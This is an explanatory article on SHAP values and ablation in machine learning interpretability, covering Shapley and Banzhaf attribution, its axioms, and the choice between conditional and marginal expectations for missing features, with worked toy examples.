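# SHAP and Ablation: Measuring What Matters in a Machine Learning Model by Removing Parts of It

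## What removing part of a model measures

A machine learning model is a function fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a patient's record, a photograph or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a risk score, a label or a guess at the next word. SHAP and ablation estimate how much a part of the model or its input matters to the output. In both methods, a researcher removes the part, runs the model again and records the change in the output. SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) does this for inputs and averages the change over every combination of the other inputs. An ablation usually removes only one part from the complete system.

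A model's input variables, such as age, a pixel or a word, are called its features. In a small model, we can learn what the features do without removing them. If a model adds two points for each year of age and ten for smoking, its coefficients show how it depends on age. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Reading the coefficients doesn't work for a neural network with millions or billions of them, because the effect of each depends on the others. A researcher can see every coefficient and still not know whether the network used age.

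Watching a model's outputs isn't enough to tell which inputs it uses. If older patients get higher risk scores, the model may be using their age or their blood pressure, which tends to rise with age. To separate the two, the researcher changes the age in the record, holds the blood pressure fixed and looks at the score. A deliberate change like this is a perturbation, and a perturbation that removes something, or swaps it for something uninformative, is an ablation. SHAP is one way of organising such removals, so the two terms overlap. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which takes two cases alike in every respect but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that one. The method suits models unusually well because a researcher can run the same model on the same record twice, changing only one thing,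 whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient with and without a fever at the same moment.

### Three choices

Anyone who removes part of a model has to decide what to remove, what to put in its place, and how to summarise the changes that follow.

The part removed may be a feature, a component or a design choice. A component is an internal part of the trained model, such as a single neuron, a whole layer or an attention head. An attention head is a small unit in the networks behind today's language models. For each word, it computes which other words are relevant and brings information from them to that word's position. A design choice is part of the recipe for building the model, such as an extra layer or a regularization technique, which discourages the model from memorising its training examples. *AutoAblation* (Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues) presents software for running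 many ablations of design choices in parallel.

These removals support different conclusions. If deleting the word "not" from a film review flips a model's verdict, the result shows that the word mattered to that model on that review. If disabling an attention head ruins the verdicts on a thousand reviews, the trained network was relying on that head. Dropping a design choice usually means training a second model without it, and that model may have learned to do the task another way, so the test compares two trained models. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) extend the same idea to training examples by training models on different subsets of the data and measuring how the output on a test case changes.

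Removing a part the model should need can show whether it relies on something else. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers masked the foreground of images to check that a classifier was not predicting from the background. If the classifier had still been right with the object hidden, it would have been using information it was not supposed to use.

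Researchers must also choose what to put in place of the part they remove. Most models accept only complete inputs, so a patient's record with no entry for age may produce an error. Covert and colleagues find methods in the literature that insert a neutral value, average the output over many possible values, or train a separate model for each set of features. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists similar options for ablating a component: setting its output to zero or to its average over a collection of inputs, adding random noise to it, or copying in its output from a different input.

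*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that replacing a part's output with zero often gives noisy results, because zeros can cause disruptions that never occur when the model runs normally. Suppose a neuron's output always lies between 3 and 5. A zero from that neuron is off-distribution, meaning that the later layers never received such a value from it in training. If the model's performance then drops, part of the drop may come from losing the neuron's information and part from the unusual replacement value, and the drop alone does not show how much each contributed.

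The last choice is how to summarize the results. Ten features form 1,024 subsets, counting the empty one, and a researcher could in principle run the model on each, but that would produce too many outputs to read easily. The simplest summary uses only the effect of removing each feature from the full set. SHAP uses a weighted average of each feature's effects across all the subsets.

Covert and colleagues also list three choices, but because they only consider removing features, they replace the choice of what to remove with the choice of which model behaviour to record, such as the prediction itself or the size of the model's error. A useless feature can change individual predictions a good deal while leaving the average error about the same, so it will look important if we record predictions and unimportant if we record error. By their count, 26 existing methods, including SHAP, correspond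 to different combinations of their three choices, and they built more than 60 new methods by combining the options in other ways.

### From sets of parts to one number

Let N be the set of parts under study, and n the number of parts in it. The value function v(S) gives the model's output, or its performance, when only the parts in the set S are present. So v(N) is the result for the complete system, and v(∅) is the result with every part removed. Because v depends on both the choice of replacement and the choice of behaviour, changing either one changes v and the numbers computed from it.

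The marginal contribution of a part i to a set S that lacks it is the change in v when i joins:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

Most ablations report one particular marginal contribution, the one for which all the other parts are present. This is the leave-one-out effect:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value averages over the other sets too. Imagine that the parts enter an empty system one at a time, in random order, and note how much v changes when part i comes in. The average of that change over all possible orders is the Shapley value of i. Written by sets instead of orders, it is

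$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction looks forbidding, but it only counts orders. There are |S|! ways to arrange the parts that come before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after, out of n! orders altogether. With three parts, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty set, 1/6 for joining each of the other two parts alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

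The leave-one-out effect is therefore one of the terms in this sum, with weight 1/n, which is a half when there are two parts and a tenth when there are ten. In any single order, the changes as the parts are added total v(N) − v(∅), so the Shapley values total the same amount. This is one of several properties that single out the Shapley value among possible ways of dividing a total. Leave-one-out effects need not add up to v(N) − v(∅).

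A SHAP value is a feature's Shapley value for one choice of v. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output when only the values of the features in S are known.

### The sickness score

Lundberg and Lee use a toy model small enough to work by hand. It computes a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with either one alone, and 2 with both. The task is to explain the score of a patient who has both.

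There are only two orders in which the symptoms can enter:

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1 | +1 |

Adding either symptom first raises the score from 0 to 5, and adding the other then lowers it to 2. Each symptom therefore has a leave-one-out effect of −3 and a Shapley value of +1. The Shapley values add up to the patient's score of 2, while the leave-one-out effects add up to −6.

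So the two measures have opposite signs, though both are calculated correctly. The leave-one-out effect compares this patient with the same patient without the fever, whose score would be 3 points higher. The Shapley value is the fever's share of the 2-point difference between this patient's score and that of a patient with no symptoms. The −3 is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know how the score will change when the fever passes, and the +1 would mislead them.

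The example comes from a small user study in which Lundberg and Lee asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to assign credit for the score of 2 between the symptoms. They compared the most common answer among 30 people with the output of SHAP and of rival methods, and report much stronger agreement with SHAP. This is decent evidence that the Shapley split matches how people share out credit, but the study didn't test whether a user of the model needs credit to be shared out, because participants were asked to do exactly that.

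### Separate terms and interactions

The disagreement has a single source, which becomes visible when the score is written as a formula. Let F be 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 otherwise, and let C do the same for cough. Then

$$\text{score} = 5F + 5C - 8FC$$

Each symptom has a separate term of 5. If these terms simply added, a patient with both symptoms would score 10. The actual score is 2. The difference of −8, which appears only when the symptoms occur together, is their interaction.

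Removing the fever removes its own 5 points and the whole −8 interaction, which requires both symptoms, so its leave-one-out effect is 5 − 8 = −3. The cough's effect is also −3. The two effects total −6 when the score is 2 because each includes the full −8, which counts the interaction twice. The Shapley value gives half of the interaction to each symptom, so each gets 5 − 4 = +1.

The same split works for any number of parts. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of terms, one for each set of parts, where the term m(T) is whatever remains of v(T) after subtracting the terms of all the smaller sets inside T. (If v(∅) is not 0, subtract it from every value first.) The two measures then become

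$$\text{leave-one-out}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

with both sums running over the sets that contain i. An interaction among three parts counts in full against each of them in a leave-one-out analysis, and for a third each in the Shapley value. In a model without interactions only the separate terms remain, every order gives the same contributions, and the two measures coincide.

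Shapley values count everything once, but an equal split loses information about whether one part can back up another. Consider two alarms, each with two sensors, both of which are firing. The first alarm sounds if either sensor fires, and the second sounds only if both do. Let v be 1 when the alarm sounds and 0 when it does not. Each sensor has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both alarms. Its leave-one-out effect is 0 in the first alarm, where the other sensor is a backup, and 1 in the second, where it has no backup. The Shapley values therefore would not help someone decide which sensor they can do without. Leave-one-out effects can also mislead, because someone who saw that both were 0 might conclude that the sensors do nothing and remove both, which would stop the alarm from sounding.

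Both measures also depend on what the researcher chooses to replace the removed part with. In the sickness example, removing a symptom meant setting it to "absent". Suppose instead that it means not knowing whether the patient has it, in a population where half the people have a fever and half, independently, have a cough. With neither symptom known, the expected score is the average of 0, 5, 5 and 2, which is 3. With one symptom known to be present, it is the average of 5 and 2, which is 3.5. With both known to be present, it is 2. A symptom now adds 0.5 if it comes first and −1.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. For the same model and patient, the value was +1 before, because the comparison was with a healthy patient instead of an average one.

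Fitted models show the same dependence on order. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, works through a random forest (a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees) that predicts whether a passenger on the Titanic survived. The example passenger is an eight-year-old boy in first class with a fare of 72. Across 25 random orders of the features, his age always raised the predicted probability of survival, by about 0.25 on average. His fare and his class raised it in some orders and lowered it in others, with average changes of 0.014 and 0.025 respectively. The chapter links the changes of sign to an important interaction between fare and class, and advises caution in reading the two averages separately. Read that way, they would suggest that neither feature matters much.

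It also makes a more general complaint, which seems right. Game theorists wanted to divide a payoff among players, but a person studying a model typically wants to know how the players affect the payoff, and the answer doesn't have to be one share per player.

### Lesions, speech systems and games

Ablation came from biology. According to *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018), researchers have removed or destroyed tissue to learn its function for more than two hundred years, beginning with experiments on brains. If an animal or a patient loses an ability after damage to one region, researchers infer that the region had something to do with that ability.

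Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into computing. In a 1975 tutorial on systems for understanding speech, he discussed removing a system's components one by one and measuring how well the rest worked. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits him with naming the technique, by analogy with biology. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) explains that ablation became useful because people who build a complicated system often do not know how much each piece contributes to the whole. The system has to keep working with a piece missing, even if less well, because a crash when a program's dictionary is removed shows only that the program needs a dictionary.

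For a time, researchers in language processing mostly ablated sets of features to see which kinds of information a system was using. Neural networks brought the method closer to its origins in neuroscience. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) argues that neuroscientists' methods might carry over to artificial networks, because neuroscientists had decades of experience with large networks that nobody designed by hand.

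The Shapley value originated separately, in Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper *A value for n-person games*. He wanted to determine what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. He started from three axioms and proved that only one value satisfies them. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described this value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", which is the average over orders given above.

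Statisticians were using the Shapley value by 2001, when Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied it to linear regression, refitting the model for every subset of the variables. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied it to individual predictions of machine learning models in 2010. In 2014 they published a method that estimates the values from a sample of the orders in which features can be added. It fills in missing features from the training data, so the model doesn't need retraining. Lundberg and Lee named the approach SHAP in 2017, and their software made it popular.

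### A cause in the model is not a cause in the world

Removing part of a model is an intervention, so it supports causal claims that observation alone does not, though these claims are narrow. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) calls a neuron causally important for a task if disabling it significantly harms performance on that task. This means that the network, otherwise unchanged, did worse with the replacement value than with the neuron's own output, not that the neuron's function is to perform the task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that networks often spread information over many neurons, and that one neuron may help represent several unrelated things. Disabling such a neuron disturbs all of those representations at once. Lesion studies of brains have the same problem.

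Removing a feature likewise measures its effect on the model's output. The experiment can show that the score depends on fever, but not that fever makes people ill. A model learns whatever patterns help it predict, and a symptom can help because it causes harm, because it accompanies something else that does, or because of how the hospital collected its records. Running the model with and without the symptom can't distinguish between these cases.

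In the sickness example, a drug that brought down the fever would raise the patient's score from 2 to 5. It would take evidence from patients to learn whether the drug also made the illness worse.

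## Splitting a prize among three men: the axioms behind SHAP

In the sickness example, the Shapley value gave fever and cough equal credit, which is easy to accept because the two symptoms affect the score in the same way. The right division is less obvious when the parts contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee illustrate this with a second story, in which three men, whom we can call Adam, Ben and Carl, answer quiz questions. Adam gets five right, Ben four and Carl none. They win one dollar for each question the top scorer got right, so the prize is $5. How much of it should each man get credit for?

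Here v(S) is the highest score in the group S, and v(∅) is 0. The men can arrive in six orders, but all that matters is whether Adam or Ben comes first:

| Order | Adam adds | Ben adds | Carl adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam before Ben (3 orders) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben before Adam (3 orders) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The leave-one-out effects are $1, $0 and $0, because the prize would drop to $4 without Adam but stay at $5 if either of the others were removed. These effects leave $4 of the prize unexplained. Either Adam or Ben could have won that $4 alone, so removing just one of them doesn't lose it. The Shapley value splits the $4 equally between them and gives Adam the remaining $1, which only he could win.

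### Three properties

Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that consist of a base value φ₀ plus a credit φᵢ for each feature present in the input. They show that six earlier methods take this form, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs of a complicated one near the case being explained. They propose three properties that the credits should have.

Local accuracy requires the base value and the credits to add up to the model's output:

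$$v(N) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in N} \phi_i, \qquad \phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$$

Game theorists call the same requirement efficiency. Missingness says that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. If x′ᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, then

$$x'_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0$$

A fourth man who stayed at home would get nothing under this rule. Consistency compares two models, with value functions v and v′. If feature i adds at least as much to every set under v′ as it does under v, its credit under v′ must be at least as high:

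$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \ge v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \text{ for all } S \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(v') \ge \phi_i(v)$$

Leave-one-out effects satisfy missingness and consistency but fail local accuracy. Dividing the prize in proportion to the men's scores is locally accurate but violates consistency. Under that rule, Adam gets $2.78 and Ben gets $2.22. If Adam had scored 4, the prize would have been $4 and Ben's share $2. But Ben's marginal contributions are the same in both cases: he adds 4 to any group without Adam and nothing to any group with him. His share goes up by 22 cents only because Adam answered one more question. Consistency rules this out because the condition applies in both directions when a man's marginal contributions are equal in two games, so his credits must be equal too.

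### Why only one split is left

By Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, the Shapley values are the only credits with all three properties. For the prize, we can prove this in a few steps if we also assume symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same credit.

In a quiz where nobody scores, the men are interchangeable and there is no money, so each gets $0. Carl adds nothing to any group in that quiz or in the real one, so by consistency he gets $0 in the real one too. If Adam and Ben both scored 4 and Carl scored 0, Carl would again get nothing, and the other two would split the $4 equally. Ben's marginal contributions in this second imagined quiz are the same as in the real one, so his real credit must also be $2. Local accuracy then leaves $3 for Adam.

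H. Peyton Young proved the general result for cooperative games in 1985. Shapley's original proof assumed additivity, which means that a player's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of the credits in each. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that describes this axiom as "not nearly so innocent" as the others. Young instead assumed efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, the last of which is essentially Lundberg and Lee's consistency. Lundberg and Lee applied his result to methods for explaining models and concluded that any method of this additive form that departs from Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

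They left symmetry off their list because they believed that consistency implied it. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), shows that it doesn't. His counterexample pays each player what he adds when the players join in one fixed order. If Ben always comes first, then Adam, then Carl, they get $4, $1 and $0. The payments add up to $5 and satisfy consistency, because each man's payment is one of his own marginal contributions, so it can't fall if all of those rise. But the rule can give equal players different amounts. In the thesis, two features that are worth 1 each alone and 3 together get credits of 2 and 1.

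Van Batenburg also found that the formula in the 2017 paper can fail to account for the full output when a feature is absent. In his example, one of three features is absent, and the formula accounts for only 1 of an output of 2. He restricts symmetry and consistency to the features that are present, corrects the formula, and proves uniqueness from Young's theorem. The thesis also contains a full proof of the theorem behind Kernel SHAP, a method for estimating SHAP values. These corrections don't change the Shapley values of the prize or of any other game, but they mean that anyone who relies on the uniqueness theorem has to accept symmetry as a separate assumption.

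Some researchers reject giving every order equal weight. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a feature fully determined by an earlier one gets no credit. The credits still add up to the right total. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) explain in *Beyond Shapley Values* that this holds for any probability distribution over orders, and that the Shapley value is the case where all orders are equally likely.

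### The theorem takes v as given

The proof began from a particular v, in which an absent man scores nothing. If a substitute who always gets three questions right takes each absent man's place instead, three substitutes would win $3, so v(∅) is 3. Adam then adds $2 if he arrives before Ben and $1 if he arrives after, while Ben adds $1 if he arrives before Adam and nothing if he arrives after. The Shapley values become $1.50 for Adam, $0.50 for Ben and $0 for the third man. They add up to $2, which is how much more the real team wins than three substitutes would.

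Both splits satisfy every axiom, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list many ways researchers have defined v for machine learning models. They conclude that the uniqueness result means little in practice because these definitions can give very different results. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes that Shapley values are unique only for a given v.

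Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that choosing v matters more than choosing how to divide it, since no method of division can correct a badly chosen v. They think local accuracy is the only axiom an explanation must satisfy, because it ties the credits to the quantity the researcher set out to explain.

### Giving up the total

Not everyone keeps even that axiom. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, set out several measures that average the same marginal contributions with different weights. The leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on joining the full group. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, weights every subset equally:

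$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

For scores of 5, 4 and 0 it agrees with the Shapley value, because Carl never adds anything and the two measures always coincide for two players. They separate if Carl gets two questions right:

| Group joined | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight | Adam adds | Ben adds | Carl adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
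| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Weaker of the other two | 1/6 | 1/4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Stronger of the other two | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both others | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | | | 8/3 | 5/3 | 2/3 |
| **Banzhaf value** | | | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values total $5 and the Banzhaf values total $4.50, so the Banzhaf values leave 50 cents of the prize unassigned. Multiplying them by 10/9 would fix the total here, but other games need different multipliers, and the rescaled values would no longer satisfy additivity.

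But the Banzhaf value has a property that the Shapley value lacks, which *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) calls 2-efficiency. If two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their separate values. If Ben and Carl merge into one player with a score of 4, that player's Banzhaf value is 2, which equals 1.5 + 0.5. Their separate Shapley values add up to 7/3, but the merged player's Shapley value is only 2. So the total Shapley value of two blood pressure readings can depend on whether a researcher enters them as one feature or two.

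The Banzhaf value is also less sensitive to errors in v, according to the bounds in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023). With ten features, v has 1,024 values. If we measure the size of a set of errors by the square root of the sum of their squares, the errors in the Banzhaf values can be at most 0.06 times as large as the errors in v. The limit for Shapley values is 0.45, the lowest possible for a method that averages over orders and so keeps the total. For leave-one-out effects it is 3.3, because an error in v(N) affects every one of them.

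A user who only wants to know which features matter most may lose little by using values that don't add up to the total. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that Banzhaf and Shapley values often rank features similarly in practice. The total matters more when the user wants to explain a particular number, such as how many points a patient's risk is above the average.

### Linear models

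In a linear model, the choice of weights makes no difference. Let the model be f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and assume that the features are independent. When only the features in S are known, each of the others contributes its average:

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j E[X_j]$$

Adding feature i replaces βᵢE[Xᵢ] with βᵢxᵢ and leaves every other term alone. The marginal contribution is therefore the same for every S, and so is any average of it:

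$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - E[X_i])$$

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the mean. For example, suppose a risk model adds two points for each year of age and ten for smoking. If the average age is 50 and one person in five smokes, the average score is 102. A 60-year-old smoker scores 130, with a SHAP value of 2 × 10 = 20 for age and 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8 for smoking. A non-smoker gets −2 for smoking, even though the model never subtracts points.

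The base value in this example is the average score, 102. Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the base value as the model's intercept, which is 0 here, but using 0 would break local accuracy. The intercept equals the average score only if the terms βⱼE[Xⱼ] sum to zero.

### Is an explanation a fair division?

Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the prize, in addition to the 30 who assigned credit for the sickness score. The most common answer again agreed much better with SHAP than with rival methods, which here included DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference input through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee don't report how many people gave the most common answer in either study, so it's hard to tell whether most people agreed on it.

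The participants also knew the rules of the small games they were judging, whereas most SHAP users see the credits and have to work out what the model does. Kumar and colleagues cite studies closer to that situation. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented and trusted it too much. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

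Kumar and colleagues think the problem is treating explanation as fair division at all. They accept that Shapley values make sense for additive models like the risk score. But if a model multiplies independent features that each have an average of zero, its expected output is zero whenever any feature is unknown, so v is zero for every set except the full one. With two features, at 10 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each gets 2.5. They would still get equal credit if one were a million and the other a millionth.

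They also draw on social science research which finds that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen, and choose the contrast selectively. In an example from this literature, a beetle species grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because long wings require it and don't require either mutation in particular. For a beetle with both mutations at the right temperature, the Shapley value is 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Temperature gets the largest value, but the leave-one-out effects of 1, 0 and 0 are closer to the explanation people prefer.

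Defenders of Shapley values can reply that these cases require something other than attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi treat local accuracy as part of the definition of the attribution problem, because the aim is to divide up the whole difference between two outputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes SHAP's failings to the usual choice of v and proposes a different one based on logic. The multiplying model gives this explanation some support. If we replace missing features with 1 instead of averaging over them, the same two features get 6.75 and −2.75, and the signs distinguish the feature that raised the output from the one that lowered it.

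Kumar and colleagues give another example that is harder to answer. A model has a single feature x, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its output is 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2, while the average score is 0, so the SHAP value of x is 2. This person might see a large positive credit for an above-average x and try to raise x further, but the score is highest at x = 1, so any change would lower it. The way we divide credit can't be at fault, because with only one feature there is nothing to divide. A different base value would change the SHAP value, but it still wouldn't tell this person which way to move x. They would need to run the model at other values of x to find out.

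## A feature the model never reads: what replaces a missing input

Most models accept only complete inputs, so to compute a SHAP value we have to fill in the unknown features. The two common ways to do this can lead to different conclusions about whether a feature matters at all. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with a model that has two features but uses only one.

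Each feature is 0 or 1, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. Half of all cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The model returns x₁. We want to explain its output of 1 for the case (1, 1). The average output is 1/2, so the two SHAP values must add up to the remaining 1/2.

Suppose we know only that x₂ = 1. In every case with x₂ = 1, x₁ is also 1, so we should expect an output of 1. This is the conditional expectation, which draws the missing features from cases that share the known values:

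$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

The marginal expectation draws the missing features from all cases, without regard to the known values:

$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here S̄ is the set of missing features. If we know only x₂, this method sets x₁ to 0 half the time, so the expected output is 1/2. The two methods agree on every other set:

| Known features | v, conditional | v, marginal |
|---|---|---|
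| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each feature enters first in one order and second in the other. With conditional expectations, the SHAP values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[(1 - \tfrac12) + (1 - 1)\right] = \tfrac14, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[(1 - \tfrac12) + (1 - 1)\right] = \tfrac14$$

and with marginal expectations they are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[(1 - \tfrac12) + (1 - \tfrac12)\right] = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12) + (1 - 1)\right] = 0$$

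So conditional expectations give half the credit to x₂, a feature the model never reads. Janzing and colleagues point out that this doesn't violate the rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because the rule applies to v and not to the model. In the conditional column, x₂ raises v from 1/2 to 1 when it enters first.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the features are only correlated. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works through a linear model of two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the model multiplies x₁ by β and ignores x₂, conditional expectations give x₂ a SHAP value of ρβx₂/2, while marginal expectations give it 0 whatever the correlation. If the features are independent, the two methods agree for any model.

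### Two approximations in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP contains both expectations. They define v with the conditional one, then simplify it in two steps:

$$E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \;\approx\; E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \;\approx\; f(x_S, E[X_{\bar S}])$$

The first step assumes that the features are independent, so we can take the missing values from any record in the background data. The second step assumes that the model is linear, so we can run it once on the average values of the missing features instead of running it on many records and averaging the outputs. Using average values can give the wrong result even with one feature. For example, Kumar and colleagues' model 2 − (x − 1)² has an average output of 0, but its output for the average input is 1.

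Kernel SHAP, a method for estimating SHAP values, assumes only that the features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, describe how it fills in the missing features. The method takes a sample of training records, replaces the known features in each with the values from the case we want to explain, runs the model on the results and averages the outputs. This average estimates the marginal expectation.

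Aas and colleagues regard the independence assumption as a defect because features in real data are rarely independent. They extended Kernel SHAP to estimate the conditional expectation instead. Janzing and colleagues reply that the quantity computed under the independence assumption was already the right one, and that the extension makes SHAP worse.

### Setting an input is an intervention

Their argument relies on a distinction from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Conditioning on X = x means selecting the cases where X happens to equal x. Pearl's do-operator, written do(X = x), means setting X to x from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it.

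Suppose again that a risk model reads a patient's age and blood pressure, which tend to rise together. E[score | age = 60] is the average score of the 60-year-olds, so it reflects their blood pressure as well as their age. E[score | do(age = 60)] is the average score after we change everyone's age field to 60 and leave their blood pressure as it was, which isolates the effect of the age field.

When a researcher runs a model with some inputs fixed, they are doing the second of these. Janzing and colleagues write this as

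$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. It removes the dependence between the inputs we set and the others, but keeps the dependence among the others, because we take all their values from the same record.

Janzing and colleagues get this result by separating a property of the patient from the number that records it. A patient's real age may affect their blood pressure, but the number in the age field affects only the model's output. We can therefore calculate an input's effect on the output without knowing how ageing affects the body.

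This also means that a SHAP value computed with marginal expectations measures the effect of changing the age input, not the effect of ageing. If the patient grows older, their blood pressure may rise too, and the score then changes through both inputs. Typing in a higher age leaves out the change that comes through blood pressure. It also can't show whether ageing makes people ill, just as the sickness score couldn't show whether fever does.

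Janzing and colleagues tested both methods on linear models, including some they fitted to smartphone sensor data. They took the correct credit for a feature to be its weight times its distance from the mean, and marginal expectations came closer to this than conditional expectations did. But marginal expectations give exactly this formula for a linear model, so only estimation error could have made them less accurate. Aas and colleagues' experiments favor conditional expectations instead, because they treat the SHAP values from conditional expectations as the truth. They find that their extension estimates these values more accurately than Kernel SHAP does. Neither set of experiments shows which quantity to choose, because each group measured how well a method computes the quantity it had already chosen.

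### Inputs that can't occur

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to be a good guess at the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S. They choose the conditional expectation because it is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. In the copy example, anyone who knows that x₂ = 1 can be certain that the output is 1, so guessing 1/2 would ignore that information.

The marginal expectation also requires running the model on cases that never occur, which in the copy example are (1, 0) and (0, 1). This does no harm when the model is a formula that returns x₁, but a trained model has been fitted only to real cases, and its output elsewhere may be almost anything. Suppose a second model returns 11 for (1, 0) and otherwise matches the first, so that the two give the same prediction for every case that can occur. With marginal expectations, v when we know only x₁ is now the average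 of 11 and 1, which is 6. The SHAP values for (1, 1) become 3 and −2.5 instead of 1/2 and 0, entirely because of the model's output for a case that never occurs. Conditional expectations still give 1/4 each.

If a hospital's model has fields for sex and pregnancy, filling in one of them from another patient's record can produce a pregnant man. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige) gives an example from census data, in which a person who has never married can end up listed as a husband. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) mentions people who graduated from high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the records, also creates impossible inputs like these. Mase and colleagues argue that users can't trust an explanation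 that depends on such cases. Someone can also deliberately build a model whose SHAP values hide what it relies on.

Rozenfeld prefers marginal expectations and describes the trouble with impossible inputs as mainly practical, since it comes from sparse data and models that extrapolate badly. This seems to understate the problem. The input (1, 0) has no correct output, so more data or better training couldn't teach a model what to return for it.

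### Estimating the conditional expectation

Conditional expectations avoid impossible inputs in principle, but we have to estimate them. We may need a separate distribution of missing values for each set of known features, and few or no training records may match the case on every known feature.

Aas and colleagues' extension can give more weight to training records whose known features are close to those of the case. It can also assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which has a simple formula for the missing features given the known ones. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proposes two methods for more complicated data, such as images. One trains a generative model to produce plausible values for the missing features, and the other trains a model to estimate v(S) without generating those values. With either method, the explanation also depends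 on the quality of the second model.

Mase and colleagues object to explaining one black box with another. Their alternative, cohort Shapley, uses only records that somebody actually observed. It starts with the whole dataset and, as each feature enters, keeps only the records similar to the target on that feature. The value function is the average prediction for the records that remain:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|C(S)|} \sum_{i \in C(S)} f(x_i)$$

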